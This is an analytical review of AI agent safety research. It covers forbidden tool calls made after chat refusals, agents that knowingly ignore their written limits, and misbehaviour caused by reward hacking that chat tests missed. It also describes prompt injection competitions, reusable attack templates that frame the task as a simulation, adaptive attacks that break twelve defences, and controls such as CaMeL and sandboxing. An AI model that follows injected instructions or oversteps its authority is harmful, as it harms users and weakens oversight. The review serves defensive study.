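The benchmarks are also proxies for how safely an agent acts. They measure bias, flattery, truthfulness and excessive refusal, and none tests whether a model would delete a database or pay a fraudulent invoice. The models hardly worked as agents in these harnesses. ReAct gave them only a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt, and they used these tools in about a quarter of the runs.

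Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving Opus out of the analysis reduces the effect of map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6, so the main result does not depend on Opus. But Opus could have influenced the prompts or the rules for extracting answers in ways that favour it, and Gringras calls for an independent team to repeat the tests with software built using another model.

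The scoring method matters at least as much. An earlier version of the paper identified refusals by keywords, which would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of its five exploratory findings.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

In 2024, researchers raised the question of whether a model's refusals carry over to its actions. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) lists among earlier benchmarks a paper from that year titled *Refusal-trained LLMs are easily jailbroken as browser agents*. Another 2024 paper, AgentHarm, found leading models unexpectedly compliant with openly malicious tasks, according to Gringras. Those models are long out of date, but newer work has measured the gap between refusals and actions more directly.

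Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They put each one to a model in ordinary chat, then again with tools that could, for example, place a trade, open a patient's record or change a grade. Code checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as entering "skip_approval" where the tool requires an approval ticket. Their main measure is

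divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to a forbidden call with tools) / (requests refused in chat).

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the harmful requests in chat, or 75%. When given tools, it made a forbidden call on about 150 of those, a divergence of 52%. Divergence was 29% for Mistral-7B, 23% for Llama-3.1-70B, 13% for Gemma 3 27B and 10% for Command R 7B. Command R's low figure is weak evidence of safety, because the model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was forbidden.

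These are open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current commercial models. In the setting with tools, the requests also named the tools and asked the model to use them, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the different wording. False alarms explain little of the gap, since the checks flagged only 1.4–3.4% of harmless runs.

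A safety reminder in the system prompt helped some models much more than others. Compared with a neutral prompt, it cut Gemma's divergence from 25% to 3% and Llama's from 37% to 11%, but Mistral's only from 25% to 23%.

Gupta and colleagues also measured the models' "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that earlier research had found distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and is linked to refusal. Adding tools weakened this signal in four of the five models, and a weaker signal made a forbidden call more likely in all five. Restoring the signal to its level in chat eliminated only some of the forbidden calls, mostly because the model stopped calling tools, not because it made safer calls. Weakened refusal therefore explains part of the loss of safety. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) uses the same kind of signal to investigate which part of an agent's input causes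 the loss, which earlier studies had left unclear.

A model can refuse a request in its text while carrying it out through a tool call in the same reply. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found such cases in all six models they tested, including 219 where the system prompt contained safety instructions. A reviewer who read only the text would have recorded these replies as refusals. Enforcing rules while the agent ran reduced information leaks in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often they attempted forbidden calls.

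Some failures to refuse come from the harness. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks when the harness had no safety-reasoning step and no refusal mechanism. When the harness had both, each model refused more than 90% of the harmful tasks and still completed at least 93% of the harmless ones. The zero refusal rate was therefore partly a product of the set-up, much like the missing answer options in map-reduce. The models could recognise most of the harmful tasks, but the original harness made no use of that ability.

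### Harms that nobody asks for

Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran seven models in the same harness on 356 office and programming tasks, in a sandbox with real tools including a browser, a command line and a messaging service. Among the runs that reached a point where something could go wrong, the share with unsafe behaviour ranged from 49% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73% for OpenAI's o3-mini. A model judged the runs, and two human annotators who read 100 of them found considerably more unsafe behaviour than it did. The study didn't include a chat version of the tasks, so it can't measure how much safety the models lost by running as agents instead of in chat.

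The pattern of failures suggests that chat training covers openly harmful requests better than dangers that arise from the situation. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely 30% of the time when the user was openly malicious, but 86% of the time when the user meant no harm and the danger lay in the situation. In one such task, an agent wrote a secret access key into a program's code. In another, several models made a private code repository public because a fired employee asked them to. Unsafe behaviour was least common overall in tasks that involved spreading abusive content, the kind of harm that chat training targets most directly.

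Such results may not hold for the next version of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4 did much better than Sonnet 3.7 when the user was well-meaning, but worse when the user was malicious. A product that switched to Sonnet 4 would have become better protected against accidents but less protected against abuse.

Training can also leave a model safe in chat but unsafe as an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied models in which reward hacking had led to broader misbehaviour. According to Gringras, safety training did not prevent this misbehaviour in agentic tasks, and standard evaluations with chat-like prompts did not detect it. This is worrying because a developer who tested only in chat would wrongly believe that the training had worked.

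### How far training travels

This evidence gives some support to the argument for training, because training keeps some of its effect when a model gets tools. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites a study by Plaut which found that safety training in agents survives later training for helpfulness. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, at least 48% of each model's chat refusals did not turn into forbidden calls under ordinary prompts, though for Qwen this fell to 34% under prompts that put more pressure on the model. The choice of model also matters in agents. Vijayvargiya and colleagues used the same harness for every model and found two Claude models and GPT-5 significantly safer than the other four, though greater capability may account for some of the difference.

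A model's safety score in chat doesn't reliably carry over to its use as an agent. Qwen and Llama both had refusal rates of about 75% in chat, but their divergence was 52% and 23% respectively, so the chat score alone could not have predicted either figure. Unlike the protection from a prepared statement in SQL, the protection from training varies with the harness, the tools and the prompt, so a developer has to run the agent to measure it.

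*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that "action safety cannot be installed in weights". A model can learn to recognise abusive text because the text itself is harmful, whereas a payment is harmful only if it exceeds the authority that the user granted. The paper holds that the text the model receives doesn't contain the limits of that authority. It concludes that actions have to be made safe by enforcing least privilege outside the model.

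The conclusion is sensible for actions with serious consequences, but the argument is overstated. Developers can put the limits of an agent's authority in its input, and in DelegationBench, models with a written policy almost always asked for permission when the policy required it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had written limits, but they often knowingly ignored them. They therefore lacked the disposition to stop, which training could in principle supply.

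Developers have begun to train models on agent tasks instead of relying on safety training from chat to carry over. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) surveys several methods. AgentAlign trains a model on examples of refusing harmful agent requests and completing harmless multi-step ones, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. Another method rewards the model for carrying out harmless requests, refusing malicious ones and asking the user to confirm sensitive actions.

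This should narrow the gap for agents like those in the training data. But most of these methods deal with tools that have names and defined arguments, so a call to delete a record is recognisable as a deletion. They may help less with agents that work by clicking on a screen.

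## Do attacks and defences carry over from one agent to another?

A developer who has measured one agent's safety can't assume the result holds for another. Attackers have a similar problem, because a hidden instruction that fools one agent may not fool another. But if attacks carry over more easily than defences do, every new configuration starts at a disadvantage. The best evidence comes from two large public competitions and a study of attacks on twelve published defences.

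### The 2025 challenge

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran the earlier competition from March 8 to April 6, 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. They tried to make the agents leak private data, adopt forbidden goals, produce prohibited content or take prohibited actions, such as opening another patient's medical records. They could send instructions to an agent directly or hide them in data the agent would read.

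The participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about 3.4% of the time. Gray Swan puts the range for individual models at 1.47% to 6.49%. Hidden instructions worked far better than direct messages, with average success rates of 27.1% and 5.7%. (These averages are much higher than 3.4% overall, apparently because the paper calculates them per session, not per attempt.)

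Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attack per target behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20–60% of the behaviours. With 100 attacks per behaviour, most models failed on nearly all of them. Attacks that had succeeded against more robust models were more likely to work on other models, and models from the same developer tended to have the same weaknesses. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou said that 15–50% of attacks transfer between models.

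These models are now obsolete. Anthropic no longer reports results on the benchmark built from the challenge, because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

### The indirect injection competition

Gray Swan's next competition covered only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios.

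In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of one marketing email and wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. To succeed, the attacker must also keep the user from noticing. Ordinary code checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and in most scenarios a model then judged whether the agent's reply revealed the attack.

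About 3.2% of these attempts (8,648) succeeded. Attacks worked against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. General ability explained little of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think that the developer's training methods matter more.

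The rules favoured the attackers in some ways. Attackers could read the whole conversation in advance and knew which tool call they had to produce. Real attackers seldom know this much. The organisers had also asked developers to switch off any filters around their models. But attackers had only one turn, so they could not adapt to the agent's response within a conversation. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

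Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 5 gives results for 1,130 attacks from the first-quarter round, which had 28 new scenarios. The probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, but it tested the Claude models without extra safeguards, which the rival models may have had.

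### Tool use, coding and computer use

Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time on agents that call tools in areas such as shopping, healthcare and finance, 3.13% on agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard, and 2.51% on coding agents. The coding scenarios used transcripts from real coding agents, so they may have resembled the models' safety training more closely than the other scenarios did.

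The ranking of settings by vulnerability varied between models, which the averages do not show. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost twice as vulnerable when it operated a screen (16.2%) as when it called tools (8.9%), and Claude Opus 4.5 was also weakest on screens. The most successful attack strategies also varied by setting. Dziemian and colleagues listed the top three for each setting, and only one strategy appeared on more than one list.

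Newer models show even larger differences between settings. Anthropic's report on Opus 5 gives these success rates for attacks on models with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards:

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |

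The three tests used different attacks and numbers of attempts, so comparisons between models in one column are more reliable than comparisons across a row. Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 in coding and eight times worse in the browser. Much of what made Mythos 5 robust as a coding agent did not carry over to web pages, so a company that chose it for its coding score and then gave it a browser would have been badly misled.

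### Which attacks transfer

To measure transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran these attacks on the 13 original models and two others, keeping the conversation and tools the same.

How well an attack carried over depended heavily on which model it had already beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25–64% of the time on weaker models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government centre that helped analyse the data, describes the same one-way pattern.

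Attacks don't always work twice, even on the same model. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally beaten, the success rate was 50% or somewhat more. So attacks that beat Opus 4.5, with a success rate of 44–81% on other models, worked there about as reliably as attacks generally do when repeated on their original targets.

Attacks rarely transferred in the other direction. About 2.5% of the 2,679 attacks (roughly 67) worked on Opus 4.5. At least half of its own 44 attacks worked again, so at most about 45 of the 2,635 attacks from other models (1.7%) succeeded.

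Gray Swan has also published 95 attacks that beat Qwen but did not work on any closed model. These are counterexamples to the idea that attacks on open models carry over to commercial products, but they do not show that attacks on Qwen never transfer. The organisers held back most of the attack data to prevent misuse, so they probably released these 95 because they were harmless to closed models. The results for all the Qwen attacks are more informative, and they suggest that a closed model's protection depends on how robust it is rather than on whether its weights are secret.

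Some attacks also carry over between tasks. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of successful attacks with nearly identical wording and found one group of 63 that covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. These attacks presented the agent's situation as a simulation, with small changes to suit each task. The other four groups each covered three to eight scenarios. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, a blog post from a company that helped run another competition, similarly reports that many of 1,433 winning attacks used the same rhetorical forms across different fields.

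The figure of 21 scenarios can exaggerate how widely the template worked. Nine models and 21 scenarios make 189 pairings, and 63 attacks can cover at most a third of them. Someone also had to fill in the right tool call in the template each time, which was easy because the competition supplied it.

### What persistence adds

A success rate of 0.5% sounds reassuring, but small chances add up over repeated attempts, just as they do against a model that checks an agent's actions. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is

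1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The calculation is a useful warning against small percentages, but its assumption of independence is doubtful.

Some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of roughly 324 for each of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. If every attempt had had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke only 13. Uneven effort may explain some of this, since participants chose which scenarios to attack.

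Anthropic's computer-use test avoids that complication by making 200 attempts in each scenario. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.54% of the time. If success had been independent of the scenario, about nine of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one successful attack, but all the successes came in a single scenario.

A simple example shows why the formula fails here. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but after 200 attempts on each scenario, the attacker will have broken almost exactly one in ten, whereas the formula gives 63%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a milder version of this pattern. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been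 independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and over 99% with 100.

Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. Attackers can improve by learning from failures, and they can reuse an attack that works. The 0.5% rate applies to people still searching for an attack. Once they find one that works on a Claude or GPT model, it should succeed about half the time on the same task. They can also look for the one scenario in ten that is weak and ignore the rest.

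Which tasks an agent fails on matters more to a defender than how often it fails on average. Anthropic reports both the share of attack attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. VentureBeat compared several developers' safety documents in 2026 and found that OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks, while Google published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3. Buyers often can't find out how well these models would withstand a persistent attacker.

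### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against attackers who knew which defence they faced. Some of the defences target prompt injection and others target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to produce prohibited content. For most of the defences, the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

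An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. The automated ones in this study all ran in a loop in which a program proposed candidate attacks, tried them on the defended model, scored the results, and used the best ones to produce the next batch. Different versions improved the candidates using the model's gradients, reinforcement learning, or an evolutionary search in which another language model rewrote the promising ones. The study also included a contest in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

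| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or markers added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for each |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for the others |
| A separate model that filters inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, over 90% for the others |
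| A hidden test that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

Attack success rates were much lower in the earlier tests. On the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks, Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the reported rate against MetaSecAlign was 2%. The results differ because the earlier tests measured only how well each defence stopped attacks written before it existed.

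People were better attackers than the automated search. On a selected group of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them.

These results are limited evidence about deployed agents. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers as much computing power as they wanted, and when attacking filters they gave the attacker the filter's confidence score, which a real product might not reveal. They chose defences that rely on a model's behaviour, so the results are weak evidence about rules that ordinary code enforces. An attack on StruQ counted as successful if the model merely printed a certain phrase. The researchers also attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to beat it, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences.

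### Why a fixed test flatters a defence

A fixed test set goes out of date as soon as developers can see it. They tune their defences on known attacks, sometimes including those in the test, so a good score may show only that the defence works against those attacks. Gray Swan gives each developer the attacks that succeeded against that developer's models. This helps the developer fix the models, but makes the same attacks a poor test of the next version.

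Averages over a fixed set of attacks also misrepresent how attackers behave, because an attacker who finds the one known attack in a hundred that gets through a filter will use only that one.

The Beam report includes a fixed test and an adaptive test of the same model. In the fixed test, Reflection AI put the same hidden message into the tool results of 11 models running in its own harness. Beam followed the message 3.1% of the time on one set of tasks and 3.6% on another. In the adaptive test, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made up to 200 attempts on each of 85 tasks taken from real agent sessions. Individual attempts seldom succeeded, but Reflection AI acknowledges that a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios. The two tests used different harnesses and tasks, so the attacker's ability to adapt does not explain all of the difference in results.

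The same attack can succeed at different rates on different tasks. Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta, followed Reflection AI's attack message 3.0% of the time on one set of tasks and 17.0% on another.

Adaptive tests can also make a model look more robust than it is. In Anthropic's coding test, Shade had learned its attacks on earlier models before Anthropic tried them on the newest ones. The fall from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5 may therefore be partly because Opus 5 is harder to attack and partly because Shade was trained on different models. A new attacker trained directly on Opus 5 might do better. Even when strong attacks fail, such a test can't prove that a defence is robust, as Nasr and colleagues point out.

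### Do attacks transfer while defences do not?

The results so far seem to show that attackers can reuse their work on the next agent, while defenders have to start again. Schneier (2026) holds a milder version of this view in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. He considers prompt injection impossible to prevent in general, but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

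There is good evidence for half of this conclusion, that attacks carry over, though they mostly transfer from strong models to weaker ones. This evidence covers only transfer between models. Dziemian and colleagues kept the conversation and the tools fixed, so they did not test whether an attack on one product works on another with a different harness. An attack written to trigger a certain tool call can't succeed on an agent that lacks the tool.

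There is less evidence than there seems to be that defences fail to carry over from one agent to another. *The Attacker Moves Second* shows that defences which stop old attacks fail against new ones, but the new attacks would have beaten them on the original agent too. To show that defences do not carry over between agents, researchers would need a defence that withstands adaptive attacks on one agent but fails on another. Nasr and colleagues found no defence that met the first condition.

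Some defences help many models at once. Reflection AI added a short policy to its harness's instructions that told the model to treat tool results as data. On the first set of tasks, the success rate of the fixed attack fell from 43.4% to 1.1% for Inkling 1T, from 32.5% to 5.2% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 3.1% to 0.3% for Beam. No model did worse with the policy on either set of tasks. The policy transferred well, but it resembles the prompting defences that adaptive attacks beat more than 95% of the time.

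Anthropic's probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, were less consistent across models. In the coding test with extended reasoning, they cut the attack success rate by about 70% for both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but only from 0.45% to 0.41% for Mythos 5. In the browser, Anthropic combined the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. No attack then succeeded on Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, even though Mythos 5 had a success rate of 29.7% without this protection. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in one environment out of 129. However, attackers made only ten attempts in each environment, and Anthropic doesn't report how much they could adapt to the two safeguards.

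Attacks count as transferable more often than defences partly because they are held to a lower standard. An attack only has to work some of the time on a second agent, while a defence has to stop every attack there. Defenders of ordinary software also have to stop every attack, but they sometimes have a mechanism that covers every possible input, such as prepared statements. None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had such a mechanism.

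The competitions have also barely tested the harness, which is the part that varies most between products. Gray Swan has set up a three-week public contest, sponsored by several developers, in which people attack production harnesses instead of simulated scenarios. If attacks that work against one of these products also work against the others, the case for the asymmetry will be much stronger.

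## Which safeguards work across many kinds of agent, and at what cost?

The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke all relied on a model to resist or detect attacks. Developers can also leave the model as it is and limit what its tool calls can do. These limits apply equally whichever model makes the calls, so they are the best candidates for safeguards that work across agents. However, they take work to set up, and they stop some legitimate tasks.

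### Four controls outside the model

A sandbox limits what the agent, or only its tools, can access on the computer. The operating system or a similar layer enforces the limits, so the developer doesn't have to predict what the model will do. IronClaw, a security-focused reimplementation of OpenClaw, runs many of its tools in WebAssembly, a format for isolated code, where they can reach only the agent's workspace. NVIDIA's NemoClaw puts a whole OpenClaw agent in a container together with its configuration, which the agent can't change.

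Network restrictions limit which addresses the agent can contact. They have to cover the browser, the command line, email and messaging, because an attacker needs only one open route. Data can leak even over an approved route. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can still make it send sensitive data in a plausible message.

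Scoped credentials limit what an agent can do on outside services, which a sandbox on the user's machine doesn't control. For example, a key might let the agent read one calendar for an hour. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A model that reviews tool calls caught the mistake. If Claude's own credential couldn't grant that role, no review would have been needed to prevent the mistake.

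A per-action policy check is a reference monitor for tool calls. Before the harness runs a call, ordinary code compares the tool and its arguments with a list of rules. An airline might require `user == ticket.user` before any cancellation, so that its agent can't cancel another customer's ticket.

Developers can test such checks without running a model. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) assumed that an attacker already controlled the model, and sent 280 harmful tool calls directly to the checking layer, which blocked 98.9% of them. The figure is weak evidence because Fokou built the system and some of its checks use a model. But the method is useful for generalising because results for deterministic checks still hold after a company switches to another model.

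The main drawback of all four controls is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because developers have to reconfigure it for each new capability.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues tested how well these controls work in real agents. They compared an agent to an operating system, with the model as an untrusted user, the harness as the kernel and tools as system calls. They then attacked OpenClaw, IronClaw, NemoClaw and Nanobot, which has a deliberately small codebase. All four used the open-weight model Qwen3.5 and mostly default settings.

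Each of the 16 attacks came from someone who could message the agent or from a malicious skill, an add-on that contains instructions and sometimes its own tools. A monitor in the operating system's kernel recorded whether the forbidden effect had occurred, so the researchers did not have to rely on the agent's report. They counted an attack as successful if it worked within three tries. Some attacks did not apply to every agent.

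| Defence under test | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interface to tools | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Isolation between users and skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Network filtering | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protected logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| **Successful attacks** | **16 of 16** | **7 of 12** | **7 of 15** | **11 of 16** |

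Sandboxing carries over from operating systems with little change. OpenClaw doesn't use a sandbox by default, and attackers could rewrite its code and steal credentials from the user's home folder. At most one of the five sandboxing attacks worked on each of the other agents. (Nanobot's sandbox is off by default, but the researchers turned it on, as its documentation recommends.)

Network filtering also works across different kinds of agent, but few of the four agents used it fully. Only NemoClaw refused to fetch an arbitrary web address, and all four sent unsolicited messages to a third party when an attacker asked.

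Isolation between programs needs more adaptation. An operating system gives each program its own memory, but these agents put every tool's results into one shared context. On all four, one user could get the agent to reveal another user's stored secret. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a separate context that contains only the data it needs. Permissions need similar work, so that a weather skill can't read private email. The harness should also lock its list of tools, because a malicious skill can otherwise replace a trusted tool with its own version.

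The paper is less explicit about which capabilities are insecure by design. Its clearest example is reading untrusted text in the same context as instructions, since no known mechanism reliably makes a model keep the two apart. Skills have a related problem because they describe how to reach a goal but are not programs. The same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model and context, so a reviewer can't determine what it will do by reading it.

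Ten of the 16 attacks failed on at least one of the four agents. The developers could therefore prevent many of them without new research by copying one another's defences, as Pirch and colleagues recommend.

### CaMeL: plan first, read later

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, addresses the shared context by dividing the work between two models. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern from 2023, in which a privileged model plans the work without reading anything untrusted, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and gives the following example, slightly adapted here.

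A user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in the team's chat and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm. The privileged model receives only this request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_email(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An interpreter made of ordinary code runs the program. On the first line, it fetches the chat messages and labels them with their source and the people who may read them. On the second line, it passes them to the quarantined model, which must return an email address. The interpreter stores the answer in `address` and labels it as coming from an untrusted source.

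Suppose an attacker posts a chat message telling any AI assistant to forward the payroll file. The message may fool the quarantined model, but that model has no tool for forwarding anything, and its answer never reaches the privileged model. The program was complete before the quarantined model read the message, so the message can't add a step to it.

The attacker can still post a false address for Bob, and the program will then run as planned with the wrong recipient. Willison's pattern alone doesn't prevent this. CaMeL therefore runs a policy check before each tool call that uses both the labels and the arguments. If the policy requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, the interpreter refuses to send the email.

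With this policy, the interpreter also refuses when there is no attacker and the address is correct, because the label records only where a value came from, not whether it is true. To avoid this, the user could type in Bob's address, or the company could declare its staff directory a trusted source and have the program look up the address there.

For this kind of attack, CaMeL's protection is more like that of prepared statements than a trained model's. As long as the interpreter works correctly and the user's request is genuine, untrusted text can't determine which tools the agent calls. It can still affect the values that the policy allows, so an attacker could, for example, get the quarantined model to write a misleading summary.

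Nikolaou and colleagues tested how CaMeL affects ordinary work by running it on 97 AgentDojo tasks, with no attacks and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. CaMeL completed 49 of them. In another 22, the plan didn't do what the user had asked. CaMeL's policies blocked at least 17 harmless tasks and perhaps as many as 26, or roughly 18–27% of the total. A better planning model would probably produce fewer bad plans, but wouldn't necessarily have fewer tasks blocked. The experiment didn't include an undefended agent for comparison, so it's unclear how many of the bad plans CaMeL caused.

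Planning before reading also makes some tasks impossible. If a user asks the agent to do whatever Anna's latest email requests, the privileged model can't write the program without access to the email's contents.

CaMeL also applies its policies to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "every incident ticket must eventually be resolved or passed on", which no single call breaks. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, translates the whole program into a model of its possible runs and checks such rules before the first tool call. In one test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL can't express. CaMeL's own checks are still needed because some facts, such as who can read a shared file, are known only when the program runs.

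### Rules for agents with one job

Safeguards much simpler than CaMeL are enough for many agents. Hong and colleagues examined the written policies for three benchmarks, which cover an airline's customer-service agent, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. They found that ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%.

The share was 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant. A language model wrote the medical requirements because that benchmark had no security policy. The airline and car results are therefore better evidence about the policies that people write, and together they come to 59 of 69, or 86%.

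Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 need only simple checks: validating a tool's arguments, restricting the format of the model's output, showing a fixed message or asking the user to confirm through a fixed dialogue. The other five, all medical, need information-flow control or a rule about the order of actions.

Code can't enforce some requirements, such as those about the agent's tone, invented facts and common sense. For example, the airline's agent may offer compensation only to customers who explicitly ask for it, and somebody has to judge what counts as asking. The airline could instead use code to block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but customers who phrased their request any other way would get nothing.

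Hong and colleagues then ran the benchmarks with and without the checks. The agents had the full policy in their instructions both times.

| Benchmark and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
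| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, no run could break an enforceable rule, because the code rejected any call that would have done so. The agents also completed more tasks. The airline improvements could be due to chance, as there were only 50 tasks, and so could the medical improvement when compared with the benchmark's original tools (64%). The study is therefore good evidence that such rules have little downside, and weaker evidence that they help agents finish their work. Agents may have completed more tasks because a blocked call returns an error message explaining what was wrong, which the model can use to try something better.

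These rules may block fewer legitimate actions than CaMeL's because they are more specific. The airline's check stops a cancellation only if the ticket belongs to someone else, whereas CaMeL's check on Bob's address stops the email even if the address is right.

Specific rules are practical only if developers know what the agent will do. The airline's agent has 16 tools, so a developer can consider what could go wrong with each. Nobody could do this for a general-purpose agent with a command line. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety, 55 of them for general-purpose agents. Only five of the 80 had checkable rules that applied across all their tasks, and all five were for agents with a specific job. In most of the others, the agent was expected to behave sensibly without any written requirements.

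For a general agent, a model or the user would have to write new rules for each task, which brings back the difficulty of turning an open request into a policy. A company can avoid much of this difficulty by deploying several narrow agents instead of a general one, if its work can be divided that way.

### Approval by habit

When rules can't settle a decision, developers often leave it to the user. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

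Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was using the study to justify a change to its product. But even if real users were three times as likely to refuse, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

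The change let a classifier review tool calls instead of the user. This "auto mode" blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Human review would have added almost nothing in this experiment, because the testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, which would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%. The classifier is still a probabilistic control. When the safety company Apollo Research tested it with attacks, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

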